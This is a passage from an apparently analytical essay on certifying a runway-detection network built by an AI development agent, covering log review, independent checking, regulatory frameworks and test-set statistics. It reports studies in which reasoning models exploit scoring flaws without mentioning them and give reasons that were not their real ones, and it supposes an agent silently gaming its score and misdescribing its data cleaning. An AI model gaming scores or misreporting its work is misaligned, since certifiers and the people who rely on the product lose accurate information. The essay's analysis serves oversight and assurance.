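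Sampling the logs is a good way to detect widespread carelessness but a poor way to find a single bad decision. The agent wrote the haze script once, before the first experiment, and every later experiment used the result. If the script appears in only one of 10,000 logs, a random sample of 90 has a 0.9% chance of including it.

A better method is to trace back from the delivered model to the experiments that contributed to it. There might be only 60 of these, and an assessor could read their logs in five hours. The logs would include the script, because the model depends on the data it produced. The assessor would still have to notice that a few lines meant to remove corrupted files also remove hazy images. They would also miss the rejected experiments, whose number matters because picking the best of 10,000 inflates the winning score.

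#### Asking another AI to read it

Another AI system is the obvious choice to read a log this long, and some developers already work this way. Bodkin and his co-authors quote one OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who sees no choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first copy's output.

Automated review can find errors. When Anthropic ran its Claude reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had missed. However, Anthropic was testing its own product.

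The larger difficulty is keeping the checker independent of the generator. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that the two may miss the same defect if they come from the same model family. If the agent treated hazy images as corrupted, a second copy might well do the same. Dykstra argues that two models with the same instructions, tools and data provide redundancy without real separation. He prefers to check an agent's work with something the agent did not write, such as an existing test suite or a conventional analysis program.

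### What a log proves without a reader

A simple program can answer some questions about the runway detector exactly from the log. It can check whether anything opened the test set before the agent settled on its final model, whether images from the same flight appear in both the training and test sets, and whether the delivered file is bit-for-bit identical to the one that passed the tests. It can finish each check in minutes, however many experiments the agent ran.

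EASA's objectives on separating data sets (DM-06), tracing data to its source (part of DM-07) and reproducing the training (part of LM-07-SL) are suited to mechanical checks. For these objectives, a complete, protected log is strong evidence even though no human understood the development. It may be stronger evidence than a human team's signed statement that nobody looked at the test data.

Other objectives need a person to judge what the log contains. A program can list the images that the agent removed, but a person has to decide whether removing them matters. The program could count the hazy images among them if each image had a visibility label and somebody thought to check for haze. It can confirm that the agent used a particular loss function, but not that the function gives enough weight to a missed runway. An expert still has to judge whether the set of images is complete, however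 long the log is.

A log that nobody reads can be used to answer questions that somebody thought of in advance. Reviewers of ordinary software also find problems they weren't looking for, because a line strikes them as odd. To get that benefit, someone who knows what a good runway detector needs has to look at the work.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

In its report, the agent says it chose its model for its steady performance in low sun. The log shows that this model had the highest validation score and that the agent selected it at once, before running the low-sun comparison. The comparison may be accurate, but the agent did not base its choice on it.

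Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for a similar gap in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a scoring flaw gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

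The second experiment is more worrying for certification, because the runway agent also spends its week pursuing a score. If it found a way to raise the score without improving the detector, it might not mention this in its report. The percentages should not be applied to the runway agent, because the models date from early 2025 and answering an exam question is very different from a week of development.

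People also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, often without knowing it, and certifiers have dealt with that for decades. An assessor can at least question an engineer, compare her account with her colleagues' and ask what she would have done if the low-sun test had failed. An agent can answer such questions too, but its answers may also be invented afterwards.

The best remedy is to treat each reason as a claim about the product and test it, so that it no longer matters whether the agent was sincere. For example, the assessor can check a claim that the model performs steadily in low sun by testing the model in low sun, or a claim that the agent removed only corrupted images by opening a sample of the removed files.

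This conversion loses some of the value of reasons. Nobody can test a runway detector in every condition, so assessors use an engineer's explanations to judge how she probably handled the conditions they did not test. An engineer who explains well why she kept the hazy images has probably also thought about rain and snow. An agent's fluent explanation doesn't support the same inference, because the agent could have written it without considering any of those conditions when it made the choice.

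Results from the AUMOVIO project show how a good compliance score can mislead. The researchers counted coding-rule violations in C functions. Human production code averaged 2.45 violations per function, while the best AI configuration averaged 1.22. The AI had added a safety check wherever the rules rewarded one. Human engineers had left out many of these checks because another part of the program already guaranteed the condition. The AI had matched the patterns the checker looked for, and the researchers concluded that its better score did not show that its code was better. An agent that writes development records to satisfy a list of objectives could match patterns in the same way.

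### Whether somebody has to understand the development

The problems so far all concern whether an assessor can get true information from the record. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026), a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, argues that even accurate documents would not be enough. Drawing on the principles of Britain's nuclear regulator, he holds that people who accept a risk should understand it well enough to make a valid decision and take responsibility. In his view, the purpose of a safety case is to demonstrate that understanding and communicate it to others.

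On this view, automation can damage a safety case while making every document in it neater. An AI system can produce arguments and evidence faster than people can absorb them. The organisation then builds up what Bloomfield calls epistemic debt, as its people's understanding falls behind what its systems can do. People are also bad at noticing this gap. Psychologists have found that we tend to think we understand complex things until someone asks us to explain them step by step.

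Bloomfield follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin, for whom understanding something means being able to use what one knows about it to reason, explain and act. The engineer in the runway example can repeat the report's reasons for the loss function, but she understands it only if she can also work out, say, what would happen if the aircraft carried a camera with a narrower view.

Bloomfield proposes two documents to show what the people involved understand. An Understanding Basis would give the argument that they understand enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person would set out what they understand, what they doubt and why they think their understanding is sufficient. Reviewers could test these claims by planting a plausible error in the material or by taking away the AI assistant. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary. An obvious weakness is that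 an AI system could draft both documents.

Bodkin and his co-authors propose a test that is harder to fake. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work and, much like examiners at a thesis defence, question the people responsible, who may use AI to find and display files but not to answer. The auditors look for understanding that existed when the team approved the work. If the audit fails, the team cannot release anything that depends on that work until it fixes the problem. Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, but the standard is realistic because nobody has to explain more about the inside of a neural network than the field can. The engineer with the runway detector would fail on process, because she could not say how the agent had cleaned the data.

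Developers' understanding of a system does not guarantee its safety, but it helps when something goes wrong. Boeing's engineers could read every line of the MCAS software, and the requirement was still dangerous. One could object that certifiers might therefore do better to judge results rather than developers' understanding. But after the MCAS failures, investigators could trace them to a specific assumption about pilots, and Boeing could change the design. If the runway detector missed a runway in haze, a team that had never understood its data would first have to reconstruct what the agent did.

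#### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra asks for less than Bloomfield does. He thinks understanding will always be partial, since large systems were too complex for any one person to understand long before AI. He therefore argues that an organisation should aim for accountable partial understanding, in which it states what it understands, on what evidence, and who is responsible for what it doesn't understand. The table applies his six conditions for this to the runway detector.

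| Condition | What it could mean for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | A statement of the weather, cameras and runways that the evidence covers |
| Inspectable evidence | Data, logs and test results that an assessor can examine without the agent's summary |
| Assigned responsibility | Named people who accept the data set and the remaining uncertainty |
| Visible residual unknowns | A list of untested conditions and of choices that nobody can explain |
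| Actionability | Information that tells a pilot when to ignore the detector and an engineer when to withdraw it |
| Temporal maintenance | Rules for which evidence expires when the camera, data or model changes |

The proposal suits agent-built models because an applicant can meet its requirements without pretending to understand 10,000 experiments. An honest list of unknowns would also be more useful to an assessor than twenty pages of fluent prose. Dykstra suggests ways to test whether the arrangement works. For example, auditors could change a camera setting and time how long the organisation takes to notice that its old test results no longer apply.

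However, the list can include only unknowns somebody has noticed. Nobody in the example knows that the haze images are gone, so nobody would list them. Dykstra accepts this limit and claims only that his conditions turn some unknown problems into known ones. An agent-built model also differs from the large systems he compares it with. No single person understands a whole airliner, but each part usually has somebody who understands it. When an agent did all the development, the named person who signs may have only the agent's report to rely on. Making that person responsible then gives the regulator somebody to blame for a failure, but doesn't give that person the means to prevent it.

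### When a development agent would need qualification

Aviation standards already require developers to show that certain tools can be trusted, a process called qualification. Under DO-178C, a tool must be qualified when it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 describes how. Its requirements are stricter for tools that could put an error into the flight software than for tools that could only fail to detect one. Tools that could insert errors fall into four grades of rigour, which match software Levels A to D. At the top grade, the tool's makers must work about as carefully as the developers of the most critical flight software.

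Compilers show how a team can avoid this burden. A compiler turns the programmer's code into the program the aircraft runs, so a compiler fault could be catastrophic. Teams still tend to leave compilers unqualified, because they test the finished program against its requirements.

EASA applied the same logic to AI in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026. It wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on unverified output for work that affects safety, EASA expects the tool to be qualified, with more rigour for higher risks. The paper describes EASA's approach for other regulators and is not a rule, but it gives an applicant who uses a development agent the choice of having the agent's output verified or qualifying the agent.

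Qualifying the agent looks very difficult at the higher grades. The agent is a neural network, so its makers, like the runway detector's developers, cannot trace requirements into its design. It is also much larger than the detector, and the applicant probably never saw its training. Qualification covers a particular version of a tool for a particular use, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

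A team could reduce the problem by giving the sensitive steps to simple programs. One program could split the data by flight, another could keep the test set locked, and a third could write the log. Each is small enough for the team to qualify. The agent would decide which experiments to run, but it could not break the separation between training and test data. Its judgement about which images to keep would still need to be checked.

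The remaining route is to verify the output independently and fully, as EASA requires, and both conditions are demanding. To verify the detector independently, the applicant needs test images that the agent did not collect, filter or label. If the team reused the agent's cleaned images, the detector would pass without being tested on haze. Full verification is harder still. A team can check a compiler's output against written requirements, but no document lists everything that the runway images must contain. An independent team would therefore find the agent's mistake only if it thought to include haze.

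An applicant who wants to use an unqualified agent must therefore show that evidence about the finished model is enough without a trustworthy account of its development. That evidence would have to reveal the agent's mistakes, or keep them from causing harm, even when nobody knows which mistakes it made.

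## Proposals and precedents for certifying the product instead of the process

Aviation engineers began looking for ways to approve a product by its own properties well before AI agents could develop one. In December 2015 the FAA held a workshop to generalise the many objectives of standards such as DO-178C. By September 2016 a group from industry and government had settled on three statements, now called the Overarching Properties. A regulator should be able to approve any product that has all three properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the wording the group finished in April 2019, but it is not official guidance.

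Holloway, a NASA researcher, introduces the idea by imagining a perfect oracle. If the oracle confirmed that some landing software had the three properties, a regulator could approve it without knowing who built it or how. Without an oracle, the regulator needs to know that the three properties are sufficient for approval and that the product has them. Holloway calls the first an assumption because nobody has conclusively demonstrated it. He also expects that regulators will still need insight into the development process, though perhaps of a different type, until there are substantial breakthroughs. The main proposal for certifying products by their properties therefore leaves a role for process evidence.

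| Property | What must be true of the product | For the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written record of its intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what stakeholders need | The requirements cover every condition in which the aircraft will rely on the detector, including haze |
| Correctness | It does what that record says under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal ones | It finds runways at the required rate in those conditions |
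| Innocuity | Any part that the record does not call for has no impact that compromises the safety assessment | Nothing else the network has learned can steer the aircraft towards a taxiway |

The working group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the Overarching Properties, using direct criteria about the product and indirect criteria about the applicant's process. Case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in both, so the group turned to written arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to build and judge these arguments. They give applicants more freedom than a checklist, but regulators need people who can spot a bad argument.

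### Applying the properties to a trained network

Intent suits an agent-built model well. To write down what the runway detector should do, engineers have to know how aircraft approach runways, in what weather and with what cameras, but not why the agent preferred one loss function to another in its 6,000th experiment.

However, the property depends on two assumptions in Holloway's text that an applicant must state but need not justify. One is that the stakeholders know enough to say what they need. The other is that the safety assessment, in which engineers identify and grade possible failures, is outside the scope of the properties. Boeing's mistake with MCAS was in that assessment. Under Innocuity, an impact is unacceptable only if it compromises the safety assessment, so a hazard the assessment underrated could pass all three tests.

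It is also unclear whether the training data belongs to the written record of intended behaviour. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) in effect treat it as part of Intent in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA sponsored their report but does not treat it as policy. They apply the properties to a hypothetical system that uses camera images to line up an aircraft's nose with the runway's centre line after touchdown. They compare the algorithm learned from the training data to the low-level requirements of ordinary software, so their argument for Intent requires that the development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples.

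On this reading, the agent that threw away the haze images violated Intent, but somebody has to examine its data to find out. An applicant could instead rely on the written requirements alone. This would make Intent easier to check but harder to satisfy, since teams use machine learning for such functions because they cannot write complete requirements.

Checking correctness requires something to compare the product with. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists a favourable case, a collision-avoidance network that imitates a table of advice that engineers had already validated. An assessor can compare the network's answers with the table without knowing how the network was trained. The runway detector has no such table, so an assessor has to use labelled test images instead, and the result is only as reliable as the labels and the choice of images.

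Paul and colleagues separate development from qualification, the activity that verifies the final component for approval. Each activity uses its own data and may not use the other's. They verify the model only twice, once after training and optimisation and once on the target computer or a suitable stand-in, whereas other methods analyse it at more stages of development. Their approach requires considerably less process evidence, which would help an applicant with 10,000 experiments that nobody has read. But their argument for Correctness still sets conditions on the training process, and an assessor needs process evidence to confirm that development and qualification were kept separate, because the model doesn't show it.

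#### Why Innocuity is the hardest to show

Engineers usually look for unwanted behaviour in software by finding code that no requirement calls for. They can't do this with a neural network, because its weights don't trace to requirements.

Paul and colleagues therefore start by listing every behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable effect on the aircraft. The list includes wrong answers to normal images that the network had not seen before, even though any trained model is expected to make some such errors. Each item must then have a requirement that deals with it, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and every requirement works, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, whatever that part does.

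The alignment system shows why the receiving equipment matters. A network that gives the wrong angle to the centre line often cannot detect its error, because it has no information beyond its training and the current image. Paul and colleagues assumed that a failure could be catastrophic and used three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own perception system. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

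If an agent trained all three networks in this design on data without haze, they could make the same mistake in haze and agree with one another, so the requirement would never take effect. Paul and colleagues offer the redundancy only as a simple illustration. Their whole argument for Innocuity depends on the list of failure conditions being complete, which they concede is hard to prove.

Daw and Holloway report the opposite result for a less critical component, a network that monitors a battery in the independent power supply of a flight recorder. Its developers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the data was representative. A likely reason they could establish Innocuity is that a wrong reading from this monitor can do little harm. When a component's errors can do little harm, an assessor could approve it without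 trusting its development, but this reasoning does not apply to a function that has to work.

### Separating data, process and model

The French white paper of 2021 by Delseny and colleagues contrasts process-based standards such as DO-178C with property-based certification, where the applicant demonstrates a set of properties of the product. It allows a regulator to combine the two approaches. Its working group of industrial and academic experts chose eight properties that it considered necessary, though not sufficient, for certifying machine learning:

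- auditability
- data quality
- explainability
- maintainability
- resilience
- robustness
- specifiability
- verifiability

Some of these properties concern the development more than the finished model. The group defines auditability as the extent to which an independent party can examine the system's development and verification. A model whose developer kept no records would fail that test even if it performed perfectly. Assessing data quality also requires access to the data. The white paper reports no consensus on which properties would be enough, so an applicant cannot yet replace the process with an agreed list of properties.

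The same group tried to work out how each choice in development, such as the initial values of the weights, could affect the safety of the final system. It found this intractable because training is too complex and opaque, so it instead assessed how each choice affects the eight properties. If experts cannot trace a single choice through training to its effect on safety, complete process evidence from 10,000 experiments would not let them do so either.

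*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging the training data, the training process and the model separately. For each, a certifier specifies the property it wants, what it will examine and how it will collect evidence. The paper's example is a program that detects malicious software from measurements of a computer's performance. The property to be certified is robustness against attackers who alter those measurements to hide their activity.

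| Factor | What the assessor checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether anyone had planted misleading samples in the training set | Pass: none found |
| Process | Whether training used two techniques for strengthening a model against attack | Fail: it used neither |
| Model | Whether the detector still caught at least about 95% of disguised attacks | Fail: it caught none |

Testing the model alone would have been enough to reject this detector. Anisetti and colleagues argue that the process result is still useful because the developer can use it to understand the failure and decide what to try next. Process evidence then serves to repair the model, and a certifier could reasonably leave it to the developer.

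The harder case for a certifier is a model that passes its test after a process that failed or that nobody can reconstruct. Anisetti and colleagues would let a certifier award separate certificates or merge the results by rules set in advance, but they don't say what the rules should be. They do give an example of a product passing without the usual precautions. Some attackers study a model's detailed predictions to work out whether a person's data was in its training set. Anisetti and colleagues argue that such an attack fails if the application returns only a label, even if its developers did nothing to protect privacy.

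That example also shows the risk of relying on the test. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) had already shown that attackers can often learn who was in the training set from the labels alone. An application that passed a test based on the older attacks could still have leaked private information. A training process designed to limit what the model remembers about any one person would have given some protection against attacks the tester had not thought of.

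#### NASA's list of evidence

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence, compiled for NASA to inform the FAA and industry. The list covers networks that stop learning before they enter service. The table gives an example from each of the list's six areas and adds where an assessor would get that evidence.

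| Area | Example of evidence | Where an assessor would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | A description of the ODD that matches the system's requirements | Analysis of the aircraft and its use |
| Requirements | A mathematical check that the requirements do not contradict each other | The requirements themselves |
| Data | Checks that the labels are right and the data covers the ODD | The development record and retained data |
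| Performance | Error rates after training and again on the target computer | The model, plus the record of the test data |
| Architecture | A filter that keeps inputs from outside the ODD away from the model | The system around the model |
| Verification | A search for failures in simulation | The finished model |

Evidence about the operating context and the requirements can exist before anyone trains a model, so an agent's involvement in training need not weaken it. The missing record does weaken the evidence for the data and performance rows. Agogino and colleagues want test data that is independent of the training data but drawn from the same distribution. An assessor who knows nothing about the training data cannot check either condition.

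Agogino and colleagues do not say how much of this evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, though they planned to address that in a later revision. Until somebody does, an applicant can use the list to decide what to collect, but not to determine whether strong results in one row can make up for a gap in another. Applicants with agent-built models need that answer most, because their gaps are likely to be in the same rows each time.

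### The FAA's position

The FAA released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024, after two years of meetings with industry. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency accepted that AI needs a new approach because designers can usually explain every aspect of a system readily, which is not the case with AI. This problem already arises when a human team develops a neural network, and when an AI agent does the development, there may be no designer to ask.

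The roadmap's seven guiding principles, as listed in slides by the FAA (2024), include using existing regulation as much as possible and distinguishing "learned" AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Another is to avoid personifying AI. This matters for agent-built models because an applicant who describes the agent as the developer may leave it unclear which person is responsible for the result.

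Paul and colleagues write that the FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for another way to comply with the rules, for software that existing standards do not suit. Their own proposal aims to reuse existing rules. Applicants would show that the neural network satisfies the Overarching Properties. For the ordinary software and hardware around it, they could either do the same or follow DO-178C and its counterparts. Applicants who chose the existing standards would still need conventional process evidence for everything except the network, including the equipment that has to catch the network's mistakes.

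In June 2026 the US government published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a three-year research project. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project ended in September 2024, so its assessment of the available methods predates agents taking over much of the development at AI companies. The recommendations support the view that current rules are not enough, but leave open how much evidence about development the new rules should require.

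### Products that arrive without a development record

Regulators have long had to deal with useful products whose makers kept poor records or would not share them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has the most explicit method. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* ask for two lines of evidence, or legs, when safety depends significantly on software.

The first leg is production excellence. The applicant shows that the developers followed accepted standards, worked under a sound quality system and tested every function. The second leg is a set of independent confidence-building measures, in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software and assesses the test programme. As part of this work for the Sizewell B power station, independent engineers carried out a detailed mathematical analysis of the code for the protection system, which shuts down the reactor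 in an emergency.

When the first leg is weak, ONR expects compensating measures aimed at the specific weaknesses, and the applicant must justify the choice of measures and show that they are effective. The second leg is still required, and strengthening it does not replace these measures. This often matters for commercial instruments, such as pressure sensors with small built-in programs, that were not designed for nuclear plants. For example, if a maker can't show that anyone reviewed its code, an independent code review would be a suitable compensating measure.

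Some gaps in the runway detector's record can be filled with equally good evidence. If nobody can prove that the agent kept the test images separate, the applicant can collect new ones. If nobody checked the labels, independent experts can check a sample. Other gaps have no clear remedy. An outside reviewer can judge a sensor's design by reading its code, but she could not learn from the detector's weights whether its developers had thought about haze.

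The method also assumes that the assessor can find the weakness. A pressure sensor's maker can tell the assessor that it never reviewed its code. The agent, however, reported that it removed corrupted images, and an assessor who accepts this without checking it has no reason to ask for compensating measures. For agent-built models, the ONR approach would work best if the assessor treated every unverified part of the record as missing.

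#### Previously developed software and commercial processors

DO-178C covers software that a developer wrote for an earlier project or sells commercially. The applicant compares the existing records with the objectives for the new use and fills the gaps. It may reconstruct missing documents by reverse engineering, or ask for credit for a good service history. The applicant can therefore submit a product without a full development record, but must still meet the objectives that the record was meant to satisfy.

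Delseny and colleagues explain that a modern processor is so complex that an aircraft maker has to treat it partly as a black box. Regulators accept evidence of the processor's maturity instead, such as its time in service, how widely it is used and whether the rate of newly discovered faults is falling. Testing the aircraft's software on the processor also tests the processor.

This is a precedent for accepting a part whose development the applicant did not see, but it carries over poorly to machine learning. Millions of phones and household devices may contain the same processor, and all their programs use it through one precisely specified instruction set. A runway detector does one job on a much smaller number of aircraft, in conditions that vary far more. Delseny and colleagues conclude that confidence from field experience is harder to justify for machine learning. For the most critical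 functions, the number of hours of use needed for statistical confidence is discouragingly large.

The white paper also compares machine learning with Kalman filters, a more promising precedent. These algorithms estimate an aircraft's position by combining a prediction with noisy measurements. As with a trained model, checking that the code is correct doesn't establish that the estimates are good, because they also depend on data and on assumptions about the noise. Aviation has a dedicated standard for satellite positioning, DO-229, which specifies the type and number of tests in detail.

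A similar standard for runway detectors could require every applicant to pass the same tests on images that an independent body collected and kept secret. The agent could not have trained the detector on those images or filtered them. But somebody would have to write a standard for each function. DO-229 also draws on precise statistics on satellite errors and the atmosphere, and nobody has comparable statistics for everything that can change how a runway looks.

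#### Reused and off-the-shelf models

Under EASA's rules for purchased models, an applicant who argued that a model from a development agent is much like one from an outside supplier would benefit only if the agent's records were good enough to rely on.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA also asks anyone who reuses a model to assess the effect of the change of use by comparing the intended behaviour, the ODD and the required performance in the old and new applications. A network trained to find runways from an airliner's cockpit might fail this comparison for a small drone with a camera near the ground, even if its original development was exemplary. Evidence of a good development process can therefore mislead when the model is reused for a different purpose.

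For an off-the-shelf model, the applicant must also analyse functions it does not intend to use and prepare to deactivate them, which reflects the same concern as Innocuity. An engineer may be able to switch off a module in a conventional program, but a large image model that can also read text or recognise faces has no separate module for either skill. The applicant could block some outputs, but the unused abilities would remain in the weights and could still influence how the model interprets a runway.

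### The FDA's attempt to certify the organisation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a different way to reduce the evidence required for each product. In 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot for medical software with nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Verily. The FDA planned to appraise each company first. Companies that showed a strong record and culture in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity could then release lower-risk products after a shorter review or none at all, and would collect data on how those products performed in use.

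The FDA hoped to examine a company's development process once, at the level of the whole organisation, because developers may update medical software every few weeks and a regulator that examines each version at length will always be behind. It reasoned that a company with a good process should produce good updates. This approach relies on process evidence even more heavily than DO-178C, which at least requires evidence for the particular product.

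The pilot ended in 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. In its final report, the FDA concluded that it would need new legislation to put the approach into practice. US law requires the agency to decide on devices, and certifying a company cannot replace that decision. The pilot therefore did not establish whether excellent companies reliably make safe software.

Development agents would make that assumption riskier. An appraisal in 2017 examined the habits of people who would go on to write the next product. A company that later handed the work to agents could keep its certificate, managers and written procedures while the way it developed software changed completely. Replacing the agents' underlying model could have a similar effect in a single day. To be useful, an organisation's certificate would have to lapse when its agents changed, which would remove much of the speed that made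 the idea attractive.

### Why European rules still ask about development

EASA rejected a clean division between product and process in 2026, when it stated that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated" from its data and learning process. This is convincing as a point about evidence. An assessor sees only the results of some tests and has to judge what the model will do elsewhere, so she needs to know what it learned from. The point applies most strongly where the tests cover little of the ODD. The statement is too strong in one sense, because identical weights on identical computers will behave alike whether a careful team or a careless agent produced them.

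OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases covering frontier training supports the same conclusion, because a safety case for training has to address both the development process and the resulting model.

The European Union's AI Act turns a similar view into a legal duty. Under Annex IV, providers of high-risk AI systems must document the steps in development, the origin of the training data, and the methods for labelling and cleaning it. They must also describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs they accepted. Annex IV goes further than EASA's learning-assurance objectives, which mostly cover what a team did, because it also requires providers to explain why they made their design choices.

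Aircraft remain under aviation law, and Annex IV of the Act does not apply to them directly. Under the Act, however, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI. A purely product-based approval would therefore be hard to reconcile with European law, even if engineers agreed that it was safe.

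Annex IV also requires providers to describe how they used pre-trained systems or third-party tools, which on a natural reading includes a development agent. But it sets no test for whether a stated reason is the real one. The engineer with the runway detector could submit the agent's polished account of how steadily the model performs in low sun. Or she could write that the agent picked the model with the highest validation score from 10,000 candidates and nobody considered the choice further. The second answer would look worse in the file, but an assessor who read it would know to retest the detector on images not used in the selection.

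## Testing and inspecting the finished model

An assessor can estimate how often a runway detector will make errors by testing it on new images, without knowing how it was developed. If she draws the images at random from the conditions the detector will meet in service, its error rate in the test will probably be close to its error rate in flight. This holds whether engineers or an AI agent designed the detector.

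Results from training can't support such a claim so easily, because the model may have memorised its training images. Under Objective LM-04, EASA asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error in training and the error to expect in operation. Its guidance gives an example that builds on the work of the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis:

gap < √[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

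Here *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, *d*, measures the model family's flexibility as the largest number of examples it can fit perfectly under every possible labeling. If a family can fit a million examples with random labels, fitting a million real ones is little evidence that the model will work on new data.

The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so one million is a modest value for a network that processes images. With a million training images, the bound on the gap between training error and in-service error is about 0.83. A detector that got 1% of its training images wrong could therefore get 84% wrong in service and still be within the bound. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA accepts that such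 bounds are often too loose for large models unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data, though it does not rule out tighter ones in future.

The MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval) tried several other bounds. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years looking for practical ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives, under EASA's management. They worked with networks that transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions, spot damage on aircraft and help drones avoid collisions. The consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) describes bounds that were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. It also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights give better values for networks that generalise worse. The report presents the consortium's views, not EASA's,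 but EASA used the first findings in its 2024 guidance and expects the final report to support its rulemaking.

A held-out test avoids the problem, because the flexibility of the model drops out of the calculation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of test cases an assessor needs:

*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

The margin *ε* is how far the true error rate may exceed the measured one. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, *n* is about 15,000. If the detector gets 2% of 15,000 images wrong, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it would get less than 3% wrong in service. The formula does not include the number of weights or the developer's skill.

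The formula divides by the square of the margin, so small margins require many test images. A margin of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.5 million. Sharper formulas require fewer images when errors are rare, but still too many for testing to confirm aviation's target failure rates.

### What the test images have to represent

The formula assumes that the assessor draws each image independently, from the same mix of conditions that the detector will meet, and labels it correctly. Fifteen thousand video frames from 50 landings aren't independent, so they may carry little more information than 50 images would.

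EASA prefers real test data but allows synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. Synthetic cases are useful for finding faults, but an assessor who mixes them into her sample is no longer estimating the error rate in service.

The guarantee also covers only the average. Suppose the weather is hazy on 0.5% of approaches. A detector that missed every runway in haze would lose only half a percentage point of its overall score. A random sample of 15,000 images would include about 75 hazy ones, which gives a margin of 14 percentage points on the error rate in haze. To know that rate to within one point, the assessor needs 15,000 images of haze. For the same precision in each of 20 conditions, she needs at least 300,000 images. The MLEAP consortium similarly argues that an accuracy target of 95% means little until somebody has looked at how the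 other 5% of cases are distributed.

The consortium also looked for ways to measure whether a data set is complete and representative. It drew on more than 80 publications and tools, and identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. No method it tested isolated even a few of these factors, and the results always needed rigorous expert analysis. Its experiments with speech data produced no helpful results.

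The most important assumption behind the test therefore depends on human judgement about weather, cameras and airports, not about the agent's work.

### How repeated use weakens a test set

The figure of 15,000 images applies to one model that the developer finished before anyone looked at the test results. If the developer instead fixes 10,000 models in advance and uses the test set to pick the best, the assessor has to allow for the chance that the winner scored well by luck. To keep the total chance of being misled below 5%, she has to keep it below 5%/10,000 for each model. Replacing ln(1/*δ*) with ln(10,000/*δ*) raises the requirement to about 61,000 images, only about four times as many as for one model.

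A development agent looks at each score before deciding what to try next, so the error in its test results can be larger than if it had fixed its models in advance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) explains that, with *n* test examples, the error grows at most like √(ln *k* / *n*) for *k* models fixed in advance, but can grow like √(*k*/*n*) when each model depends on earlier scores. Ignoring constant factors, a developer who made 10,000 submissions of the second kind would need around 100 million test images to be sure of a one-point margin.

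A developer can learn about the test labels from scores alone, even without a detector. Suppose he answers "runway" or "no runway" at random for each of 10,000 test images and asks for his score. He repeats this until he has 10,000 sets of answers, most of which score within a percentage point of 50%. He reverses the answers in any set that scores below 50%, so that it agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, as the sets above 50% already do. He then takes the majority answer for each image. The slight agreements add up, and the combined answers score about 79% on that test set. On new images he would still be right only half the time.

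A held-out test can overstate a model's accuracy even when nobody cheats. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label, all at random. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that showed the same correlation in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, even though the analyst had used that data only to check individual attributes. Because the labels were random, no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

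The table gives the number of test images needed to support the same claim, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. In the third row, a remedy limits what the developer learns from each submission.

| How the developer used the test set | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Once, on the finished model | about 15,000 |
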